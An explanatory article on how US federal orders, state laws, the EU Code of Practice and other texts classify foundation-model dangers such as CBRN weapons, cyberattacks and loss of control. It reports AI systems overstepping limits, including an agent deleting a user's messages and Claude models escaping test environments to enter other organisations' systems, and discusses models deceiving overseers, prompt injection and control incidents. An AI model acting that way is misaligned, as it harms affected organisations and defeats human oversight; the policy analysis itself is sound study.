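# Classifying dangerous uses of foundation models into threat categories for government response

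## Foundation models, dangerous uses and the bodies that classify them

Threat classification for foundation models means sorting the dangers of advanced AI into a short official list, so that a government knows what to do when one of them arises. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A threat category is a kind of danger named in an official text, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or escape from human control. In the United States the practice goes back to Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for one that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The European Union, China and several US states have since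 written their own lists. These lists overlap but are not identical, and how a government responds depends largely on what officials attach to each entry, such as a level of ability that triggers safeguards, an agency in charge, a plan or a test.

### Why one model serves good and bad ends

Most older AI models did one job. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels its input "weapon" or "non-weapon". Such a model has few uses beyond the one its makers had in mind. A foundation model is trained more broadly. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust repeatedly until the model becomes good at predicting the next word in books, articles and web pages. After this stage, called pre-training, the weights contain information about much of human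 knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples for a particular use, such as conversation.

Rescorla lists translating, analyzing medical images, programming, finding software flaws and proving new theorems as abilities of foundation models, and notes that many of these come from the general model without special tuning. He expects existing models to take on further tasks once someone connects them to the right tools. This is a problem for regulators, because an inventory of what a model can do may go out of date even if its developer never changes the weights again.

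A model learns harmful skills from the same training that gives it useful ones. An engineer repairing a program and an intruder trying to break into it both start by looking for its flaws. Rescorla describes dangerous output as "qualitatively similar to legitimate use cases", and by default a model tries to do what the user asks. Developers therefore have to restrain it by training it to refuse certain requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Both restraints sometimes fail, partly because free-form language is hard to check against a policy and partly because a model may answer the same request differently at different times.

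Restraints are weaker still on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, with little loss of ability, and the developer cannot recall a model after release. Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical and that policy should deal with the downstream effects instead. That is probably true for phishing and fake images, for which open models are already good enough. It is less clearly true of dangers that only the most capable systems pose. Rescorla also says that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly six months to a year, which gives governments some time to prepare. The value of that time differs between categories, which is one reason to have them.

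### Misuse, misbehaviour and theft

Official lists often group together dangers with different origins. "Cyberattack" might cover a criminal who uses a model to break into a company, a model that breaks into a company while pursuing some other task, and a thief who breaks into an AI developer to copy the model. The damage may look much the same in the logs, but stopping each attack means dealing with a different party.

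In a case of misuse, a person wants to do harm and the model helps. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives as examples a model that assists in creating a bioweapon and a state that runs many accounts with one AI provider to orchestrate cyber operations. The key measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. A model that repeats what a search engine would find in a minute provides very little uplift, even if its text looks alarming.

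A foundation model can misbehave without anyone intending harm. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but a trained model can surprise even its designers, including on inputs similar to those in its training data. The consequences can be more serious when the model works as an agent, with tools to send messages, edit files or run commands. Rescorla explains that an agent uses a tool by producing a special piece of text, which a surrounding program reads before carrying out the action. The kind of error that produces a foolish sentence in a chatbot can therefore cause an agent to delete files. He mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent started deleting all her messages. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

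In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced "control incident" as a formal term for AI misbehaviour in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super Intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the means of human oversight. The definition extends beyond actions against computer systems to include making unauthorized payments and moving machinery without permission. NSA's announcement of the guidance (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance also covers actions that affect no outside party, such as a breach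 contained within the developer's organization.

In theft, the model itself is the target. Rescorla puts the cost of training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights avoids both that cost and the developer's filters. A slower method is distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this through more than 3 million exchanges. That is a small number compared with the 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025, and Rescorla doubts that providers can screen out all such traffic. Theft injures nobody by itself, but it matters for public safety because the developer has no control over the copy, and whoever holds it can misuse it undisturbed.

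Some cases are hard to assign to one category. Rescorla discusses distillation as a way of extracting a model, which makes it similar to theft. Raunak and Cihon list "model theft" among attacks on AI, but they put distillation under misuse when the purpose is to train an uncensored model. Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent reads and follows them. To the agent's owner, this looks like misbehaviour by the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA nonetheless regard the action as instructed, because the instructions came from an adversary, and so do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction matters because an investigator who mistakes a hijacked agent for a faulty one will look for a defect in training while the attack continues.

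### Hazard, threat, risk, incident and severity

Officials use "hazard", "threat", "risk", "incident" and "severity" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. A can of petrol in a garden shed illustrates the differences. The petrol is a hazard because it can cause harm whether or not anyone intends it. A neighbour who likes lighting fires and knows where the key is kept is a threat because he has both the inclination and the means. Risk combines the likelihood of a fire with the damage it would do. The owner can lower the risk by hiding the key or by moving the shed away from the house, though moving the shed leaves the neighbour just as much of a threat. If the shed burns, the fire is an incident, and its severity is the grade the fire brigade gives it, from a scorched door to a ruined street.

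The hazard in a foundation model is its dangerous ability, which a capability test measures. The test does not identify who has a motive to misuse that ability. Security engineers use a threat model for that, which Rescorla defines as a description of the possible attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. Governments use "threat" more broadly, applying it to loss of control even though that may involve no attacker.

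Definitions also differ on when a danger becomes an incident. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls an event involving an AI agent a near-miss if no control incident followed but there was a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the same guidance reprints, an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" a system is already an incident. Raunak and Cihon's working definition for misuse and malfunction requires that harm has occurred. A count of "AI incidents" therefore depends heavily on the definition used. The three agencies advise developers to settle their criteria and severity scores in advance, and suggest grading by what the agent did and how far it affected systems inside or outside the organization.

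### What a class decides

Classifying dangerous uses of foundation models in advance helps a government avoid having to work out who is responsible in the first hours of an emergency. The class assigned to a case determines whom officials warn and what they may order, which agency leads, and what testers must check.

If testers find that a new model is unusually good at exploiting flaws in common software, software makers and the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids need to know. If the model instead gives real help towards a biological weapon, the warning is of no use to them, but health and biosecurity officials can act on it and will want to keep the details from spreading. If an agent has escaped a test environment, its developer is both the source of the problem and best placed to end it. For such cases, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers build in advance ways to block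 or terminate an agent, preserve the evidence, verify containment before resuming work, and notify the government and anyone affected. These practices are voluntary, and whether an agency can compel a developer to follow any of them depends on the law that applies to that class of threat.

In NIST's planning, the category of an AI incident shapes the response. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had tasked NIST with bringing AI into the standards and methods that incident response teams use. Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing this work into two parts. For attacks on AI systems, NIST would update its existing cybersecurity guidance, because defenders already have procedures for a compromised system. For misuse and malfunction, it would write new recommendations emphasizing harm to national security and public safety. This division is convenient for cybersecurity teams, but it groups criminal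 use with system faults. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which keeps the same broad division. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the work still to do.

Classification has several linked steps. Lawmakers or officials name a category, such as cyberattack. An agency sets a threshold within it, the level of model ability at which safeguards or government measures are required. Planners then group cases that share warning signs, a lead agency and measures into a threat class, and each class has a response. A class may be narrower than the category, since an attack on a power grid and an online fraud are both cyber matters but very different emergencies. Testers measure models against the threshold, and officials use the results to judge whether the response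 is due. A category triggers no response until someone sets a threshold, and if nobody can test models against it, the response may come too late or for no good reason.

### The bodies

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, develops voluntary standards and guidelines. It houses the centre that tests advanced models, which has had three names in about three years. The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), published a day later by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of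 national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI kept the security testing and was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are only examples, but nuclear weapons and loss of control are not among them.

CAISI was renamed in 2026 after President Trump issued Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. The order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The six tasks listed in NIST's *Center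 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Many of the centre's best-known evaluations, including those of Chinese models, carry the earlier name, CAISI.

The new vocabulary can mislead because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. US official documents now use it for everything that federal law already defined as AI, including modest programs that make recommendations, so an "SI control incident" does not imply a superhuman machine. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), points out that the order does not change existing statutes but starts work on a new legal definition. The firm also warns that federal wording may diverge from state laws and international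 standards. Giella found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations. Its duties are more settled than its place in the government hierarchy. In October, Reuters cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

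NSA handles classified work. It is the agency for signals intelligence and codebreaking, and it also defends national security systems and now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. Its role grew with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under that order, NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark, which NSA uses to decide which models count as frontier models, according to *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* from the German technology site Heise. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the operators of civilian networks and infrastructure defend themselves. The order's measures for CISA, the Treasury and other agencies include a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House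 Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models and has no power to regulate them. Like CAISI, it began in 2023 with "Safety" in its name, which it changed to "Security" in February 2025. NIST lists joint work by the two bodies from before and after their name changes, including a test of a model before its release. The European AI Office is part of a regulator, the European Commission, and supervises how developers apply the EU AI Act's rules on "general-purpose AI models", the Act's nearest equivalent to foundation models. In China, TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, does much of the classifying. Its documents set out in technical terms what Chinese regulators expect of AI developers. In 2024 it issued a framework for AI safety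 governance with its own classification of risks, and it revised the framework in 2025.

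## The categories in United States federal orders and agreements

Between October 2023 and September 2026, the US government issued or signed four lists of dangerous model abilities, and no two of them match. The earliest is part of the definition of "dual-use foundation model" in section 3(k) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register. The order imposed reporting duties on companies that develop these models.

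### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Much of the definition concerns how the model is built. Developers train it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from raw data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in a wide range of contexts. The minimum size is specific to the order. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in a report on downloadable models that AI researchers use "foundation model" without a minimum size, and that some foundation models have no dual-use abilities.

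The remaining condition is that the model performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The three examples are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many potential targets, and permitting the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

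The weapons and cyber examples are narrower than the labels people usually give them. The weapons example requires a model to help non-experts, so a model that only helped a state laboratory improve an existing weapon would not fit it. The cyber example requires a model to both find and exploit flaws, so a model that only writes convincing phishing emails would not fit it.

These gaps matter less than they might because the words "such as by" make the three listed dangers examples, so a model that seriously endangers the country in some other way also meets the definition. For instance, a model that could help someone bring down the payments system by fraud alone would qualify as a threat to national economic security, although fraud is not one of the three examples. The government therefore did not need a new order for each new danger. However, developers could not tell from the text which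 other dangers the definition covered, and no agency was assigned to look for dangers the order did not name.

The same order lists different threats in its definition of a model, its reporting requirements for developers and its testing instructions for the Energy Department. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws), companies had to report any red-teaming results they had on biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The Energy Department had to build tests for nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure and energy-security threats. Chemical weapons appear in the definition and the Energy Department's instructions but not in the interim reporting list, and self-replication appears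 only in that list.

The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the definition to abilities that a model does not show when it is released, so testing the released model is not enough to determine whether it qualifies. A chatbot that refuses every question about weapons still meets the definition if a modest amount of further training would bring out dangerous answers. The ease of modification depends on who is doing it. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides whether outsiders may retrain it. The order does not define ease by a measure such as a budget or a number of hours, and techniques for modifying models improve. A model could therefore start to meet the definition a year after release, even if its weights have not changed.

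A model meets the order's definition even if users receive it with technical protections against its unsafe capabilities. In the terms used earlier, the order classified models by hazard and left risk for later. That was sensible because refusals and filters often fail, and it stopped companies from escaping the reporting rules by adding a filter. But it also put a closely guarded model in the same class as a freely downloadable one with the same abilities, though the second is much harder to contain. The order addressed this difference by requiring companies to report how they protected the weights and what they had done to reduce the dangers.

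The control example differs from the other two because it describes what a model does rather than how someone uses it. In the other two, the model helps a non-expert who wants a weapon or an attacker who has targets. In the control example, the model itself deceives people and escapes their oversight. One could stretch the wording to cover a smuggler who uses a chatbot to fool customs inspectors, but the smuggler is himself a human in control of the model, so "human control" would be an odd name for what he evades.

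Testers cannot measure uplift here, because there is no user whose performance they could compare with and without the model. They have to find out whether the model can deceive its overseers and whether it is inclined to, and that inclination may vary between settings. The sentence on safeguards also fits the control example badly, because it is about preventing users from "taking advantage" of an ability, and no user does so here. Because the example specifies deception, it would not cover an agent that openly broke out of its test environment, though the general wording about serious risk might.

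### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The definition set no numerical thresholds for "serious", "substantially", "powerful" or "easily", so a company could not be sure whether its model qualified. For the reporting duty, which rested on the Defense Production Act, the order set temporary compute thresholds that applied until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data.

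The lower figure fits awkwardly with the definition. Gene and protein sequences are hardly "broad data", and a model trained mainly on them may well have fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Some models would therefore have triggered the duty without clearly being dual-use foundation models. The drafters were probably worried about small, specialized biological models and had no better place to cover them.

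A separate provision, under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models, used compute as a proxy for cyber risk. It treated a model as potentially able to assist malicious cyber activity if its training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a sufficiently powerful computing cluster. There was no separate compute figure for evasion of control. Under the interim rules, a deceptive model had to be reported to the government only if its training also passed one of the compute figures, and the rules then required test results on self-replication but not on deception.

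The reporting duty covered training plans, the ownership and protection of weights, and red-team results. It gave the government no power to delay or forbid a release.

### From rescission to "demonstrable risks"

President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded order. The definition lost its legal force, but the dangers it listed remained part of federal work. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the administration's plan as prioritizing national security assessments and biosecurity measures, among other things.

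The next list appears in CAISI's mandate of June 2025, which NIST now publishes under the centre's new name. It covers "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves the list open, as in the 2023 definition, but "demonstrable" restricts what officials may add to it, presumably to risks that a test can show. Biden's order, by contrast, asked the Energy Department for tools to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, which are not yet demonstrable.

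The categories have also become vaguer. The 2023 definition described acts, such as helping a non-expert obtain a weapon, from which a tester could at least begin to design an experiment. CAISI's mandate names whole fields to examine, such as "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity", without specifying how much ability is too much. It also attaches no consequence to a bad result.

The mandate dropped radiological and nuclear weapons without giving a reason. One reason may be that much knowledge of nuclear weapons is classified, while CAISI's evaluations are not. The mandate does direct the centre to coordinate with the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It also dropped evasion of human control, though CAISI is to assess adversaries' systems for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". Deception by a model thus remained a named concern only when the model came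 from a rival country. CAISI could still study an American model that deceived its own developer, but only under the general heading of demonstrable risks.

### One category in Executive Order 14409

According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the spring of 2026 the administration had reportedly spent months debating models that could greatly speed up cyberattacks. Trump signed the resulting *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It classifies models by one kind of ability.

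Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not include the 2023 wording about automated discovery and exploitation, and it sets no minimum model size. It also does not mention modified models or safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether NSA tests a model with its filters on. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order does not define "covered frontier model". In effect, the classified benchmark determines what the term means, and Semafor reported that the White House does not plan to publish the details.

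The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others. The sentence that gives him this power comes right after the words about the threshold, so "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a model exceeds it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O’Brien take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. NIST has only a consulting role, whereas in 2023 it was to write the testing guidance and the Commerce Department was to collect the reports.

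A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. All of this is voluntary, and Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) identifies some continuity with the Biden White House, which obtained voluntary testing commitments from leading developers in 2023.

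The order created the class of covered frontier models because of a danger, but it also treats those models as useful tools. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and the Treasury to form the vulnerability clearinghouse with industry as a voluntary partner. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Cyber therefore has a threshold, an official who applies it, a repair programme and a criminal sanction, which is more than any other category in the four documents has.

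National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days after the order, addresses control of AI systems. The memorandum, which the Congressional Research Service describes alongside the order, requires the national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This is a condition on the government's own purchases, so a model that fails it may be unsuitable for the Pentagon but does not become a covered frontier model as a result.

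### Unintended hacking in the White House Accord

The fourth list is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft, and adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

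The document is about a page long, plus signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They are also to "ensure" that none of their models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters story, reports the same areas and hacking clause.

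The areas named in the accord are almost exactly CAISI's, but the hacking clause is new. CAISI's mandate mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, whereas the clause applies to the signatories' own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause to a series of disclosures from three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

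The clause is broader than the control example of 2023 because it does not require deception, so it covers a model that breaks into a system openly. It is also narrower, because it applies only to technical systems. The Accord would cover a model that misled its overseers in conversation, or quietly did its work badly, only through the general word "alignment". Companies promise to "monitor" the named areas but to "ensure" that unintended hacking does not occur, which is a much stronger promise and, judging by the record of that summer, a harder one to keep.

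The rest of the Accord concerns supervision inside the companies. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports. None of these steps involves reporting to a federal agency. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the president calling the agreement "morally binding" and cites a line in the text saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. The companies therefore decide for themselves what level of capability, in biosecurity for example, calls for action. At the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that this lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day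 of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

| Document | Cyber | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Conduct of the model | Can the list grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, definition (October 2023, rescinded January 2025) | Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Weapons, for non-experts | Weapons, for non-experts | Weapons, for non-experts | Evasion of human control by deception or obfuscation | Yes: "such as by" |
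| CAISI's mandate (June 2025, reissued under the new name) | "Cybersecurity" | "Biosecurity" | "Chemical weapons" | Not named | Covert behaviour, in adversaries' systems | Yes, for "demonstrable" risks |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Advanced capabilities, above a secret threshold | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | No |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | "Cybersecurity" | "Biosecurity" | "Chemical threats" | Not named | Unintended hacking or access to systems | Yes: "areas like" |

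### Narrow and broad lists

The federal list of threat categories shrank to a single entry in June 2026 and grew again in September, but only in a document that is not legally binding. People disagree about whether the government should attach real consequences to one category or to many.

The administration mostly implies its reasons for keeping the list short, through the word "demonstrable" and the complaint about "overly burdensome regulation" that opens Executive Order 14409. Those reasons are stronger than their brief statement suggests. A tester can check in a laboratory whether a model can break into a target system, and the trial harms nobody if the system is a copy. It is far harder to establish how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can ethically run the experiment to its end. For loss of control, experts do not even agree on which test results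 should cause alarm.

A short list is also easier to act on, because each added category needs specialists, secure facilities and an agency willing to take charge. An agency that has to examine each new model for a dozen dangers may not examine any of them well. Advance notice is more useful for some dangers than for others. If a model can find software flaws, thirty days' notice gives defenders time to use it to find and repair some of them. Thirty days is less useful when a model gives real help with a pathogen, since no health service can prepare a vaccine in a month, though there might be time to strengthen the model's safeguards.

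Defenders of the cyber threshold could add that it will often also pick out the models that are most dangerous in biology or most capable of evading control, because the models that are best at hacking tend to be the best at most other things. The order also does not limit the government to cyber questions once it has access to a covered model, although the government's agreement with the developer might restrict how it uses the model.

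The orders and agreements leave a gap if a company builds a biological research model that is mediocre at hacking but gives substantial help towards a biological weapon. Biden's order would have required the company to report on the model if its training passed the compute threshold, and to include any red-team results on biological weapons. Under Executive Order 14409 it is not a covered frontier model, so no period of government access begins. CAISI may test it if the company has a voluntary agreement, but CAISI's mandate does not specify what should follow a bad result. If the company has signed the Accord, its board will receive a report. The company, CAISI and the board might all know about the danger, but none would have a federal instruction to take any particular action.

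Theo Bearman, one of the researchers whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, calls the focus on cyber "understandable" but wants the designation to take account of CBRN abilities and the autonomous acceleration of AI research. Otherwise, he argues, the government may not see these dangers until they materialize. The argument from measurement does not answer this concern about warning time. If officials list only risks that can already be demonstrated, what they list will depend on the progress of testing methods, and a danger that is hard to test will be left out however serious it is.

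O'Brien identifies a gap within the cyber category. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. The order lets a developer ask about models still under development, but the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so the access period never begins for a model that stays inside the company. He wants the benchmark to cover such models regardless of the developer's plans for them. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may set the criteria too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

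On balance, the critics have the better case on reporting, and the administration has the better case on intervention. A government can request information on many dangers without imposing much burden, as the 2023 order did, and reserve more burdensome measures for the dangers it can measure. The present arrangement does not separate reporting from intervention. A model below the cyber threshold is not subject to early access, which is the only opportunity the order provides to examine it for other dangers. Officials can change the threshold in secret at any time, but it must still be based on cyber capability. Adding biological weapons or loss of control to the designation would require a new order or an act of Congress.

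## The categories in state, European and Chinese rules

A model below the secret federal cyber threshold may still fall under the rules of California, New York or the European Union, each of which defines the dangers it covers. China lists more dangers than the two states do, although its main classification is not binding. All of these texts include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they sort those dangers differently and add different ones, so an attack can meet the European definition but not California's.

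### California's floor of harm

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" by how much harm a model might do and by the route to that harm. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model must stand to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

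- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or acts in the same unsupervised way to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An attack that kills nobody can still reach this harm floor, because serious injuries count along with deaths. But the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that carries out a hundred separate frauds of $20 million each would fall far short of the floor, even though the losses total $2 billion. The law does not define where one incident ends and the next begins. This is a problem for cyberattacks, because one piece of malicious software can hit many victims over several weeks.

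The minimum threshold for an AI catastrophe is about the scale of a major natural disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes such a catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and finds this consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. Emergency planners are more used to working with such figures than model testers are. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a network, but the number of people hurt would depend on whose network it was and how quickly the staff restored it.

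SB 53's weapons provision is broader than the 2023 federal definition, which covered help for non-experts. The California provision concerns the quality of the help, so it would also cover a model that gave expert-level assistance to a trained chemist. Its control provision, unlike the federal one, does not require deception. However, its cyber provision leaves out attacks that a person directs with a model's help, even though the findings at the start of the act list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction.

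The act also excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form, provided that the source is not another foundation model. This resembles a test of uplift. Without the condition on sources, developers could treat a dangerous method as public once another company's chatbot had revealed it.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to foundation models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, so the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what the framework must cover. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier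 model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the state has no similar regular process for identifying new kinds of danger.

### New York's replacement text

New York has had two versions of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which define the danger differently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come through either a CBRN weapon or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and whose conduct, if committed by a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Loss of control was not a separate route to critical harm, although developers had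 to test for it.

The 2025 text also covered misuse by people. Harm inflicted by a human counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

When Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The memorandum is quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes. She had already agreed amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the original article. Its definition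 of catastrophic risk is California's almost word for word, with the same floor, routes and exclusions. A separate section provides that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Without that section, a one-day fall in share prices after a minor breach might have passed the $1 billion mark.

The codified article of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, its requirements for developers are known but not yet binding.

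Other states have borrowed from the same text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that Illinois's S.B. 315 and a Massachusetts bill also use a figure of 50 people. CSIS describes it as a number of deaths, but the California and New York texts also count serious injuries. Every American bill in the comparison covers CBRN weapons and either serious crimes or cyberattacks with little human control. SB 53 was the first to add loss of control as a separate risk, and Illinois, Massachusetts and New York followed. Shared wording makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several states, but it also means that a gap in the California definition is likely to be a gap in the others.

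### Four named risks and an open search in Europe

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses such a risk. Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. The Code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a company that does not sign it must show compliance another way.

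The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, names four risks that every signatory must assess. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the damage they could do, so help for a skilled weapons maker counts as well as help for a beginner. The cyber offence entry also includes both lower barriers and greater damage, and concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including those on critical infrastructure. The entry on loss of control lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

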